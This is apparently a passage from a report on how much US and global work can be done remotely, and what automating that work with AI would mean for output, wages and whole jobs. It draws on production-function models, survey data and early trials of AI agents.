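Dingel and Neiman counted an occupation as one that people can do entirely from home unless it met any of 15 conditions. Seven concern working conditions, such as whether the average worker uses email less than once a month, is exposed to infection at least once a week, or spends most of the time walking or wearing protective equipment. The other eight concern activities that workers rate as very important to the job, such as handling objects, operating vehicles, repairing machines or dealing directly with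 the public.

They then weighted each occupation by its number of workers and found that 37% of US jobs can be done remotely. These jobs account for about 46% of wages if everyone works the same hours, which means they pay about 45% more on average than other jobs.

The method can only rule jobs out, and it doesn't count obstacles that merely make working from home difficult, so Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound. As a check, each of them also rated the occupations by hand. They agreed with each other about 85% of the time, and their ratings classified slightly fewer jobs as doable from home than the survey rules did. Under both methods, no construction jobs can be done from home, but the results differ for engineers and architects (61% of jobs by the rules, 88% by hand) and for personal care (26% by the rules, none by hand).

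The estimate also fits a survey, cited by Dingel and Neiman, in which 35% of American respondents worked entirely from home in May 2020. The survey is good evidence of how much work people can do from home in an emergency, which may be more than they can do well in an ordinary year.

### Barnett's recount by task

In 2025, Matthew Barnett made a new estimate of remote work for Epoch AI, this time to identify work that computer-using AI agents might soon take over. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O\*NET as remote or in-person based on its description. It labeled about 34% of the tasks as remote.

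That figure is a share of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to the 37%, which is a share of jobs. If every occupation had the same mix of tasks, a third of all tasks could be remote even if no job were fully remote. Barnett found that only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and 18% had all of their top three. Even these occupations may not be fully remote, since a less important task could still have to be done in person.

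Barnett attributes the gap to the pandemic, which he says temporarily changed people's standards for what they could adequately do remotely. Dingel and Neiman, unlike Barnett, were asking what work could continue during a lockdown. Barnett's explanation is plausible, but the two methods would probably give different results even if the standards were the same. Dingel and Neiman count a job as remote unless one of their 15 conditions rules it out, whereas Barnett excludes an occupation if even one of its top five tasks must be done in person. He also reports a share of occupations and they report a share of jobs, so a small occupation affects his 13% as much as one with a million workers.

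He did little to validate the labels. He read a small random sample of tasks and thought the labels seemed accurate, but he reports no error rate and no comparison with a second model or person. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) also had a language model label O\*NET tasks, for exposure to automation. They compared the results with earlier measures, repeated the labelling with another family of models, reworded the instructions and inspected the labels directly. These checks don't guarantee correct labels, but they would catch some mistakes that a quick read would miss.

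Labelling errors matter most for the 13% figure. If GPT-4o recognises a remote task 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an occupation whose five main tasks are all remote has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing. Ignoring occupations that pass by mistake, a true share of 17% would then be measured as 13%. The 34% figure is less sensitive to labelling errors because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

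### One teacher, counted several ways

Secondary-school teaching meets all of Dingel and Neiman's conditions for remote work. According to O\*NET's *Secondary School Teachers, Except Special and Career/Technical Education*, almost all of the teachers surveyed use email every day, and few work outdoors daily. Of the eight activities that could rule the job out, the most important is dealing with the public, which scores 58 out of 100, below the 75 that corresponds to "very important".

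The 15 conditions miss much of what keeps a teacher in the classroom, and none of them concerns physical closeness. More than half of these teachers work at arm's length from other people, and another 35% work closer than that. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 26% had to work in low postures in 2024. The conditions miss even more for teachers of younger children. In O\*NET's *Elementary School Teachers, Except Special Education*, 95% of teachers report working "very close (near touching)" to others.

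Barnett's test gives the opposite result for the secondary teacher. The five most important tasks are encouraging students, giving lessons, keeping order, preparing materials and classrooms, and adapting teaching methods. A teacher can't prepare a classroom from home, so the job fails the test. The top three tasks are less clear because three tie for second place, but in an ordinary school the job fails whichever two of them are counted.

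The full list has 32 tasks. On one plausible reading (GPT-4o's labels may differ), a teacher in an ordinary school can do 14 of them (44%) remotely, including planning courses, grading homework, keeping records, writing reports and meeting parents. If the school moves its lessons to video, six more become remote, including lectures, counselling and tests, and the share rises to 63%. This is only because the standard for an acceptable lesson has changed, since the teacher's abilities and duties stay the same.

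Suppose the teacher earns $70,000. Dingel and Neiman's method counts one remote job and $70,000 of remote wages. Barnett's top-five test does not count teaching as a remote occupation. Dividing the salary equally among the teacher's tasks would make about $30,600 of it remote, but the tasks don't take equal time. If the teacher spends 30 hours of a 45-hour week with students, only a third of the time is remote, or about $23,300 of the salary.

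| Way of counting | How much of the teacher's job is remote |
|---|---|
| By job, using the 15 conditions | All of it |
| By occupation, using the five main tasks | None of it |
| By task, in an ordinary school | 44% |
| By wage, with pay divided by hours | $23,300 of $70,000 |

Dingel and Neiman classified 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible to them when so many schools were teaching remotely. They calculate that reversing that classification would lower the national total from 37% to about 31%, which is probably the better upper bound for ordinary times.

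### What people actually do from home

The most useful current figures come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey of American workers. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Americans worked about 26% of their paid days from home in July 2026. Over the preceding year, 12% of full-time employees were fully remote, 26% split the week between home and workplace, and 62% were always on site.

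These figures may be slightly high. People answer the survey on a computer or phone, so it misses people who use neither, and Barrero and colleagues say it may include too many people who are comfortable with technology. Single months are also noisy. In FRED's *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* series, which uses the same survey, the fully remote share was 13.3% in March 2026 and 10.2% in April.

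The survey's 12% is close to Barnett's 13% only by coincidence. Barnett counted occupations by their main tasks, while the survey counts employees by where they worked the previous week. Many people whose jobs could be fully remote go to an office because their employer wants them to. Barrero and colleagues find that employers offer fewer fully remote jobs than employees would like.

Before the pandemic, people worked from home much less than they could have. *Work from home, AI, and the labor market* (Davis, 2024) reports that the share of paid days worked from home rose from 0.6% in 1975 to 7.2% in 2019. Using survey answers from before the pandemic, Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37% of jobs could be done remotely. Broadband, video calls and shared online files were already widespread by 2019. Davis argues that without the pandemic the shift to remote work would have taken decades, and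 that it lasted because working from home went better than people had expected.

In spring 2020 the share of days worked from home briefly exceeded 50%, which seems inconsistent with an upper bound of 37%. Much of the discrepancy is probably because the survey at that time counted only people who were still working. It included accountants working from home, for example, but not waiters whose restaurants had closed.

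Counting days at home also understates how much work could be done remotely. An accountant who answers email and reconciles accounts at her office desk could do both from home, but the survey records a day on site. The 26% is therefore better read as a rough minimum for the share of working time that people could spend remotely, at the quality employers now accept. That share could be higher than 37%, because the 37% figure leaves out the remote tasks in jobs that also require someone on site.

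### Lower shares in poorer countries

Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries. More than 40% of jobs in Sweden and the United Kingdom could be done remotely, but fewer than 25% in Mexico and Turkey. In countries with less than a third of US income per person, the share may be only half that of the US. Poorer countries have proportionally more people working in farming, construction and street trade, and fewer in offices.

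Even these lower figures are probably too high for some countries, because they assume an occupation involves the same work everywhere. An office clerk in Laos may use a computer much less than a clerk in Ohio. Fernando Saltiel avoided this problem by using surveys of workers in ten developing economies. He found that between 5% and 23% of jobs could be done from home. His figure for Ghana was roughly 5%, compared with 14% by Dingel and Neiman's method. For Laos it was 9%, compared with 21%.

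Other researchers pointed out that a family on a small farm can obey a stay-at-home order and keep working. Counting such farmers substantially raises the share of jobs that can be done from home in some poor countries. This makes sense for studying a lockdown but not for the milestone, because an AI with a computer and an internet connection can't weed a field.

Garg and colleagues also find large differences between countries in how much work could be automated. They estimate that current technology could take over a meaningful part of 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan and 61.6% in China. These figures include automation by robots and simple payroll software, so they don't measure the share of work that can be done remotely. But they show how much estimates for the same list of tasks can depend on local conditions.

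Most of the world's workers live outside rich countries, so the worldwide share of jobs that could be remote is almost certainly below 37%. An AI that met the milestone could directly do a smaller share of the work in Ghana than in Sweden.

### What moves the boundary

A change in standards can make work count as doable remotely without any new technology, as it did with the teacher's video lessons, and a later change can reverse this. Among Americans with a graduate degree, the share of paid days worked from home fell from 36.0% in 2023 to 32.7% in 2026, according to Barrero and colleagues. Davis had predicted a modest rise over the five years from 2024. He may still be right, but the overall share has so far fallen from about 28% to 26%.

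Medicine is harder to classify, because a remote version of a service may be a different service. Many doctors saw patients by video during the pandemic, and Epoch AI notes that this care may have been worse in ways that official output figures did not capture. An AI that handles video consultations as well as a doctor still can't replace a visit in which someone has to feel a swollen abdomen. Dingel and Neiman's figures largely avoid the issue, since they count only 5% of jobs among doctors, nurses and similar workers as possible from home. Anyone counting tasks instead of jobs has to decide whether "examine the patient" includes doing so through a camera.

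Firms can also reorganise work so that more of it is done on computers. Davis gives the example of a five-person team whose members each work from home on a different weekday. Only 20% of their workdays are remote, but the whole team is never in the office on the same day. In March 2024, 40% of work meetings had at least one remote participant. Once a meeting takes place on video and its documents are online, an AI can attend too, even if most of the people are in the office.

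Reorganisation could probably make the most difference to jobs that involve contact with the public. For about 8.6% of US jobs, this contact is the only condition that rules out remote work. If a bank replaced its counter service with video calls, its clerks could work remotely with the same knowledge and customers. If every such job moved online, the upper bound would rise from 37% to about 46% of jobs, which matches the wage share only by coincidence. The real change would be smaller, because some customers would refuse to switch and some of the work would turn out to need a person on site.

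The warehouse worker with a phone camera is a more extreme case, since only the judgement becomes remote. O\*NET's task list describes how firms divide work between people now, so neither study can show how much judgement firms could separate from physical work if an AI could supply it.

For the 99% question, the narrow reading of "fully remote jobs" starts from the 12%, and the wider reading covers at most 37%, or about 31% without teachers. Barnett used his 34% as the remote share of work in his estimates of economic growth, but it is a share of listed tasks, which may differ from the share of hours or pay.

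| Measure | Figure | Fit for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US jobs people could do entirely from home (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% | An upper bound on fully remote jobs | Reflects pandemic standards, especially for teachers |
| US wages paid for those jobs (Dingel and Neiman) | 46% | Estimating how much pay is at stake | Assumes equal hours in every job |
| Remote tasks in O\*NET (Epoch AI) | 34% | Finding activities that AI agents might reach | Doesn't measure hours or pay; little validation |
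| Occupations whose top five tasks are all remote (Epoch AI) | 13% | Finding occupations with a remote core | Sensitive to labelling errors; ignores occupation size |
| Full-time US employees working only from home (Barrero and colleagues) | 12% | Counting the fully remote jobs that exist now | Depends on employers' office policies |
| Paid US days worked from home (Barrero and colleagues) | About 26% | Tracking remote work over time | Misses remote tasks done in the office |
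| Jobs people could do from home in ten developing economies (Saltiel) | 5–23% | Correcting estimates based on US occupations | Covers few countries |
| Tasks exposed to automation, by country (Garg and colleagues) | 3.3–61.6% | Comparing automation of all kinds | Doesn't measure remote work |

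## What automating all remote work would do to output

Matthew Barnett estimated that if AI did all remote work, US output would at least double and could grow more than tenfold. He used the same 34% remote share throughout, and nearly all of the range comes from varying one other number, which measures how easily remote work can replace in-person work.

### Barnett's production function

A production function is a formula that gives total output for any amounts of labour and other inputs. Barnett's Epoch AI article uses a standard one with two kinds of labour:

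Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, R is the amount of remote work and N is the amount of in-person work. The weight of remote work is α, which Barnett set at 34%, and ρ determines how well one kind of work replaces the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0.5 when ρ = −1 and 10 when ρ = 0.9.

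In this formula, an AI that does remote work counts as extra remote workers. Barnett therefore treats automation as an enormous increase in R, while N stays about the same unless displaced office workers take in-person jobs.

He explains σ with two cases from economic history. Farming was most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies. Machines then made food much cheaper, but people didn't want unlimited amounts of it, so they spent the savings on other things. Farming's share of the economy shrank, as happens when σ is below 1, and it is now only 1–2% of US output. In Britain during the Industrial Revolution, powered looms and spinning machines made cloth cheaper, but the textile industry became a larger part of the economy, as happens when σ is above 1.

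The formula reproduces both patterns. Suppose remote work initially earns 34% of all income and AI then multiplies the amount of remote work done by a thousand. Its share of income falls to 0.05% if σ is 0.5, shrinking as farming's did, and rises to 99.6% if σ is 10.

### Working through the numbers

If A, R and N start at 1, so does Y. At a σ of 0.5 the function simplifies to Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). Doubling the amount of remote work raises output to 1.20. Ten times as much gives 1.44 and a thousand times as much gives 1.51. Accounts, contracts and code would be practically free, but output could never pass 1/0.66, or about 1.52, however many digital workers there were, because the country would have no more plumbing or nursing than before.

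The ceiling on output rises if displaced remote workers take up in-person work. Of every 100 workers, 34 start out remote and 66 in person. If half of the remote workers switch, the in-person group grows to 83, and output can reach at most about 1.9 times its starting level. Barnett assumed that half would switch and described the result as a doubling.

*GATE* (2025), a larger Epoch AI model that links investment in AI to automation and growth, offers two extreme alternatives for what happens to displaced workers. Either they all move to the remaining tasks, or they all leave the workforce for good. In Barnett's function with a σ of 0.5, these alternatives give ceilings of about 2.3 and 1.5.

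The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level. The last column assumes that half the displaced workers switch to in-person work.

| σ | Remote work ×10 | Remote work ×1,000 | Remote work ×1,000, half switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 241 | 241 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 303 | 303 |

With a thousandfold increase in remote labor, moving σ from 0.5 to 4 raises the output multiple from 1.5 to 241, but moving it from 4 to 10 adds only another quarter. A forecaster therefore mostly needs to know whether σ is above or below 1, and needs only a rough estimate if it is above. What happens to displaced workers matters only when σ is low, because in-person work is then the scarce input.

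At a low σ, the ceiling on output depends heavily on the remote share, α. Barnett's 34% is a share of listed tasks, but α should reflect what employers pay for remote work. Dingel and Neiman's figures, 37% of jobs and 46% of wages, raise the ceiling to about 2.4 times current output if half of the remote workers switch to non-remote jobs. Counting only the 12% of full-time employees who now work entirely from home lowers it to about 1.2 times, if they earn average pay. The milestone could therefore double output or raise it by a fifth, depending on whether "fully remote jobs" means jobs that could be done from home or jobs that already are.

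### Barnett's evidence that σ is high

Barnett's main evidence comes from 2020, when about a third of US workers switched to remote work. Real GDP fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may reflect the millions who left the labour force. Barnett considers the fall small given how suddenly people stopped working in person. He argues that it should have been far larger if remote and in-person work were poor substitutes.

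A rough calculation supports this argument. Suppose people did 7% of all work at home before the pandemic, close to the 2019 share of paid days, and another 33% then moved home. The production function predicts that output would fall by 31% with a σ of 0.5, but by only 4% with a σ of 10. The actual fall was much closer to 4%, even though the pandemic also reduced output in other ways.

Barnett also fitted the function to US data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9. He says this exact figure needs "a huge grain of salt" because the model isn't robust and the data cover only one country.

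His second source of evidence was research on skilled and unskilled workers, reasoning that remote work is more mental than physical and often requires a college education. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put the elasticity between the two groups at 1 to 3. It also found that researchers were more likely to publish low estimates, which suggests a true value of about 4. The comparison is loose, since surgeons and teachers are skilled workers who mostly have to be present. The studies also measured ordinary changes in the number of graduates, which are far smaller than a thousandfold increase.

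The pessimistic value of 0.5 is based on the elasticity of substitution between food and everything else, which economists often put at around 0.5. Barnett considered food and other goods about as hard to substitute for each other as anything in the economy, since no other good can replace food for someone who is starving.

He concluded from this that US GDP would very probably more than double if AI did all remote work. He thought a tenfold increase was probable and a hundredfold one possible. Spread over ten years, a doubling means growth of just over 7% a year and a tenfold increase means more than 25%. With his preferred σ of 10 and a thousand times as much remote work, his own function gives an increase of about 300-fold, or 77% a year, which is far more than the tenfold increase he called probable.

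The high estimates also depend on a great deal of hardware. Barnett assumed that one digital worker needs 10^14 operations a second, so ten billion of them would need about 250 million H100 chips. That is 250 times the computing power of all Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024, by Erdil's estimate. He thought it could be available in the early 2030s. If a worker needs 10^15 operations a second, Cotra's central estimate for the brain, ten times as many chips are needed. The amount of hardware hardly matters at a σ of 0.5, because a tenfold increase in remote work already brings most of the possible gain, but at a σ of 10 output depends almost entirely on how many digital workers the chips can run.

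### The bottleneck reply

In March 2025 a critic replied to Barnett on an online forum, arguing that the pandemic provides little evidence about the work that matters most here. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to do remotely. An accountant working from home doesn't show that remote work can replace a cleaner, a surgeon or a firefighter. The US government also spent heavily to support the economy, which Barnett's calculation left out. Both problems make σ look higher than it is.

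The first objection seems decisive to me as far as the pandemic evidence goes, and it can be put more simply.

The accountant who moved from the office to her home kept doing the same tasks. Remote tasks such as bookkeeping did not replace in-person tasks such as bricklaying.

Barnett accepted that output may have held up because a large share of work could always have been done remotely, rather than because remote work is a good substitute for in-person work. He thought this mattered little, since a larger remote share also gives AI more to take over, but it greatly changes the size of the effect. If half of all work is remote and σ is 0.5, output can at most double, or triple if half of the displaced workers switch to in-person work. That would still be an enormous change, but it is about a hundredth of what a σ of 10 implies.

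The critic also argues that σ may change as remote work becomes abundant. Barnett's function assumes that it stays constant, and nobody has data on anything like a thousandfold increase in remote work. To show how the assumption could fail, the critic built a model with two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Both use remote and in-person work, but the accountants use more remote work. Customers buy from both firms.

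In this economy, σ is a weighted average of how easily each firm can replace in-person work with remote work and how readily customers will buy more accounting and less bricklaying. At first the customers' flexibility has more weight, so σ is high. As remote work becomes nearly free, both firms spend a growing share of their budgets on the in-person work they can't avoid. Cheaper remote work then lowers their prices less and less, and σ falls below 1.

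The critic tried several settings. In one, the firms could hardly change their mix of remote and in-person work, but output still rose about fiftyfold because nearly everyone moved into accounting, which needed almost no in-person work. In another, both firms needed a substantial amount of each kind of work, and output stalled at about 2.3 times its starting level, even though σ began at about 10, the value in Barnett's optimistic case.

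The critic chose these settings to make a point and didn't estimate them from data, so the 2.3 isn't a forecast. Comparing the two settings is more useful, because it suggests that the size of the boom depends on how much in-person work even the most computer-based businesses need. An accounting firm that still has to send somebody to count stock is closer to the second setting, unless that person only has to film the stock with a phone and an AI does the rest.

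Barnett's lower bound is also open to question. According to the critic, the food figure comes from a paper on inflation policy in developing countries, where the value, between 0.34 and 0.6, was more or less a guess. Studies of how industries use each other's products often find values much closer to zero. At a σ of 0.2, output can rise by at most 11%, or about 40% if half of the displaced workers switch.

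The economist Ben Golub, reviewing *GATE* for Epoch AI, objected that this model also keeps the relationship between people and AI fixed, whereas he expects it to change as AI improves. An AI that does routine work and makes experienced staff more valuable may later supervise or replace them.

### Who gets the income if physical work stays scarce

If in-person work holds output back, the people who do it should be able to charge more. Marc Bara (2025) works out one version of this in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. He starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on that model in *Discussion*, summarise its main result as economic growth that comes from computing power and no longer depends on human labour. In the model, workers' share of income falls towards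 zero.

Bara changes one assumption: he divides tasks into cognitive and physical ones and supposes that at least one essential physical task can never be automated, however much computing power is available. People then keep a fixed share of income forever, even when AI does all the cognitive work.

His worked example gives cognitive and physical work equal weight. AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and labour's share of income drops from 100% to 50%. Automating physical work needs ten million times more computing power, so AI takes it over only after about 92 years, and labour's share then falls to zero.

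The 50% is an assumption more than a finding. Bara uses the special case where σ equals 1, in which each kind of work always earns a share of income equal to its weight in the formula. With a different σ, the result changes completely. In Barnett's function, after a thousandfold increase in remote work, people doing in-person work would receive 99.95% of the income at a σ of 0.5 and 0.4% at a σ of 10. (Barnett's function leaves out machines and buildings, whose owners would take some of it.)

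The dates are just as sensitive to the assumptions. Bara's economy has only about half a million full-time workers, and its computing power grows by 22% a year. If it had 50 million workers and everything else stayed the same, AI would need about 35 years to take over the cognitive work.

Setting σ to 1 also means that physical work slows growth but doesn't cap it. If cognitive and physical work have equal weight and computing power grows by 22% a year, output grows by about 10% a year even if the amount of physical work never increases. If σ were 0.5, the same economy would eventually stop growing.

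### Three scenarios for 2030

Barnett and Bara consider where the economy might end up. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for how far the economy could get by the start of 2030, but gives no probabilities for them. Anthropic's research institute published the paper in September.

In the model, AI affects only tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4% of US workers. Other occupations, such as construction, are unaffected because the model leaves out advances in robotics. Cognitive occupations cover much more than remote work, since they include nurses, teachers and shop assistants.

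Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, the same as Barnett's pessimistic case, but apply it more strictly. Barnett's function treats a digital accountant as another remote worker, while theirs treats a contract review by an AI and one by a person as separate products that replace each other imperfectly.

The scenarios differ in how much work AI can affect, how widely people use it and how much it helps. Some uses of AI help workers and others replace them, and automation may also create new tasks for people.

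| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on work done with AI | – | ×1.35 | ×1.57 | ×2.2 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
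| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The top three rows explain most of the difference in GDP. The gain in productivity is roughly 0.6 (labour's share of income) times the share of work AI can affect, times the share of that work done with AI, times the logarithm of the gain on each task. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The same formula gives 0.7% in the modest scenario and about 14% in the extreme one. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, so they hardly diverge before 2028.

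Productivity accounts for less than half of the 32.4% GDP gain in the extreme scenario. Most of the rest comes from investment, which leaves the country with 56% more capital, such as data centres and machines, than it would have had without AI. The size of the GDP gain and the direction of the wage change both depend on how readily investors supply that capital, which Korinek and colleagues had to assume. If capital is much harder to obtain, GDP is 21% higher than without AI and average wages are 9% lower. If it is available without limit at the usual return, GDP is 43% higher and average wages are 30% higher.

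In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 33.6% higher because their labour has become scarce. This is Bara's effect on a much shorter timescale. Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

In this model, the productivity gain on a task is the same whether AI helps a person or does the task alone. Replacing workers mainly affects how income is divided and how many people have to look for other work.

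The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues raises output less than Barnett's most pessimistic one, even though both use a σ of 0.5. AI does a similar share of all work in each, 30% in the extreme scenario and 34% in Barnett's. The main difference is how much work AI supplies. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI makes the affected work 2.2 times as productive, while Barnett multiplies the amount of remote work by at least a hundred. In Barnett's production function, 2.2 times as much remote work raises output by only 23%, while an unlimited amount raises it by 52%.

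The 15.4% growth rate is for a single year in which AI is spreading quickly through cognitive work. In the model, AI can spread only to the 62.4% of work in cognitive occupations, so growth from this source would have to slow as AI approached that limit, unless robots could take over the remaining work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave robotics out.

*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts US GDP in January 2030 at $33.56 trillion without AI and $44.44 trillion in its extreme scenario. News coverage has tended to focus on the extreme figure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted it at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October and admitted that it sounded far-fetched. AI does roughly half of knowledge work in that scenario, though Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reported that it would do almost all of it.

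Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median result was that GDP would be 8.6% higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Most respondents presumably had no particular growth rate in mind when they answered.

### Research and the weakest links

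An AI that could do all remote work could also do much of the world's research, and faster research could keep raising output after the one-off gain from cheap office work. Barnett left this effect out of his calculation and thought the omission made even his optimistic case conservative in one respect. In his production function, doubling every input exactly doubles output, but he argues that larger populations have historically also produced more new technology, so output has grown by more than the inputs.

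Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds very little by 2030. Research gets a share of GDP that rises only slowly, so its budget grows about as fast as the economy. New ideas also become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. In the extreme scenario, that stock is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Research in the model never improves the AI itself, so they say the figure is probably a lower bound. Aschenbrenner expected this missing feedback to matter most.

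The effects of past inventions are some reason for caution about expecting faster growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that the long-run growth rate of the US economy stayed at about 2% a year, even though computers and the internet changed people's lives profoundly and earlier inventions made research more productive. Perhaps the country needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at that rate. But none of them could do whole categories of work without people, so this record is weaker evidence about AI that could.

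Charles Jones, one of Korinek's co-authors, expects growth to speed up only slowly because people will long remain essential to some tasks, which he calls "weak links." In other work, he uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2 between tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that this low σ produces nearly all of the slow growth in Jones's model and stops mattering once AI can do the weak links too. That may be right about an AI that can do everything, but automating remote work would leave all the physical weak links in place, so σ would still matter a great deal.

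*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* suggests two changes to models like Jones's. The first is to count digital workers as a separate kind of labour that grows with investment, since slow growth in the number of human workers is the main limit on output. Digital workers would ease that limit for remote tasks but not for physical ones such as repairing a pipe. The second is to let people and machines do the weak-link tasks together, so that better machines make people more productive. For example, a beginner could repair a pipe by following an AI's spoken instructions. Such help would raise the limit on output even without robots.

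## Automating remote tasks and replacing whole workers

In Barnett's production function, an AI that does remote tasks counts as extra remote workers. But most evidence about AI concerns single tasks, while the 99% question is about whole jobs. Even if an AI could do each of the 29 tasks O\*NET lists for accountants on request, a firm might still need its accountant, depending on what else she does and how often the AI gets a long piece of work right from start to finish.

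### What a job holds beyond its listed tasks

O\*NET's list of tasks for accountants includes reconciling accounts. It doesn't include the fact that one of the firm's offices always enters its invoices a week late, so a discrepancy there early in the month usually means nothing. The accountant knows this because she has worked at the firm for four years. An AI that didn't know it would report a nonexistent error every month or, worse, change the accounts to fix it.

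In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected models to learn such things from a company's documents and old messages. That works only if somebody wrote them down, which remote work has made more likely. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter essay about junior office jobs, describes how the pandemic pushed companies to turn informal routines into support tickets, shared documents, Slack threads and dashboards. An AI taking over a fully remote job therefore has more to read than one joining an office where people settle things in person.

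The accountant also decides what to do next. She may notice that a client's travel costs have doubled and ask why, or stop producing a report that nobody reads. Tests of single tasks don't measure this, because whoever writes the test has already chosen the task.

A human worker also improves when people correct her. If her manager explains in March that a client wants freight costs shown separately, she still shows them that way in October. If a new recruit takes five hours of the manager's time a week at first and one hour after six months, while an AI that forgets its corrections always takes two, the AI needs less supervision at first but more after six months. This illustrates Cotra's earlier concern about learning on the job.

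Part of her work is dealing with people, such as getting a client to send missing receipts without annoying him, or teaching a junior colleague. Forked Lightning describes a study of software engineers by Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, who found that senior engineers wrote more code when they worked from home because they spent less time mentoring. Judged only by the amount of code written, this would have looked like a gain, even though the company was losing some of its training.

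A human accountant is also answerable for her mistakes. If she files a false return, her firm can dismiss her and a regulator can take away her licence, so she has good reason to check it. Software can't be penalised in these ways, so someone at the firm has to accept the blame for what it files. Because this is partly a matter of law and trust, it affects whether firms would replace her more than whether AI could do the work.

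A person can do all of these activities through a computer, except for taking legal responsibility. An AI that could replace 99% of remote workers would have to do them too, so the argument doesn't show that the milestone is out of reach. But it does mean that an AI's scores on separate tasks make the milestone look closer than it is.

### Twenty steps in a row

Long pieces of work are also harder than their parts because errors accumulate. Suppose a month-end close takes 20 steps, each relying on the one before, and an AI gets each step right 95% of the time. It would get all 20 right about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If the AI or a colleague catches and fixes half of the errors, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of a correct close rises to about 60%.

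| Success at each step | 20 steps | 20 steps, half the errors caught | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 36% | About 0% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 95% to 99% accuracy per step looks small on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles the number of correct closes. This is one way AI could seem impressive for years before fairly quickly becoming able to take over a job.

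The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. An AI might misread the client's instructions in 5% of months and get every step wrong in those months, but make no mistakes in the others. Its average per step is still 95%, and so is its share of correct closes. Or it might do 19 steps perfectly and always fail at the twentieth, say because it can't log in to the bank's website. Its average is again 95%, but the AI never finishes a close. An employer would care a great deal about this difference, which the average doesn't show.

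The model underestimates the AI's success rate when most errors do little harm. If only one mistake in five spoils the result, the effective success rate per step is 99% and the AI succeeds 82% of the time. Repeated attempts also help when there is a reliable way to tell which one is correct, such as checking a bank balance. An AI with a 36% chance of success has a 74% chance of getting at least one correct result in three independent attempts. But retrying doesn't fix a mistake that can't be undone, such as sending a payment to the wrong supplier.

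People also make mistakes in long chains of steps. An accountant who gets each step right 99% of the time would get nearly one close in five wrong if no one caught the errors. Firms get by because accountants reread their own work and colleagues and clients query odd figures. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that a model might need only a little extra training to learn to stop and double-check, since it already had most of the ability. If he was right, the 60% column describes AI better than the 36% one, and catching errors matters about as much as avoiding them.

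### Ho's three tasks

In early 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to hand over parts of his own job to AI agents. He chose three tasks that he or his colleagues had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the agents to attempt each one, and asked whether he would use the result.

One was the web page for *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, which has more than 40 adjustable settings. Ho gave Claude Code the paper and the original page and asked for a copy. It quickly produced a working site with attractive graphs, but many of the site's predictions were wrong and it lacked the tool for comparing scenarios. Ho estimated a 10% chance that an AI would succeed on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

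Ho based this partly on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. He expected the time horizon to reach about a day by December, and thought the web page would take a person several days. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours by May, so progress was somewhat ahead of the trend he used.

Another task was to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 received the survey data and some earlier articles as style guides. Its first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. Ho then gave it two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments, as he would expect from his own colleagues. The revision fixed some problems and introduced others, and he concluded that he would rather start over. Even with two rounds of comments, he gave AI a 5% chance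 of success by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2028 or early 2029.

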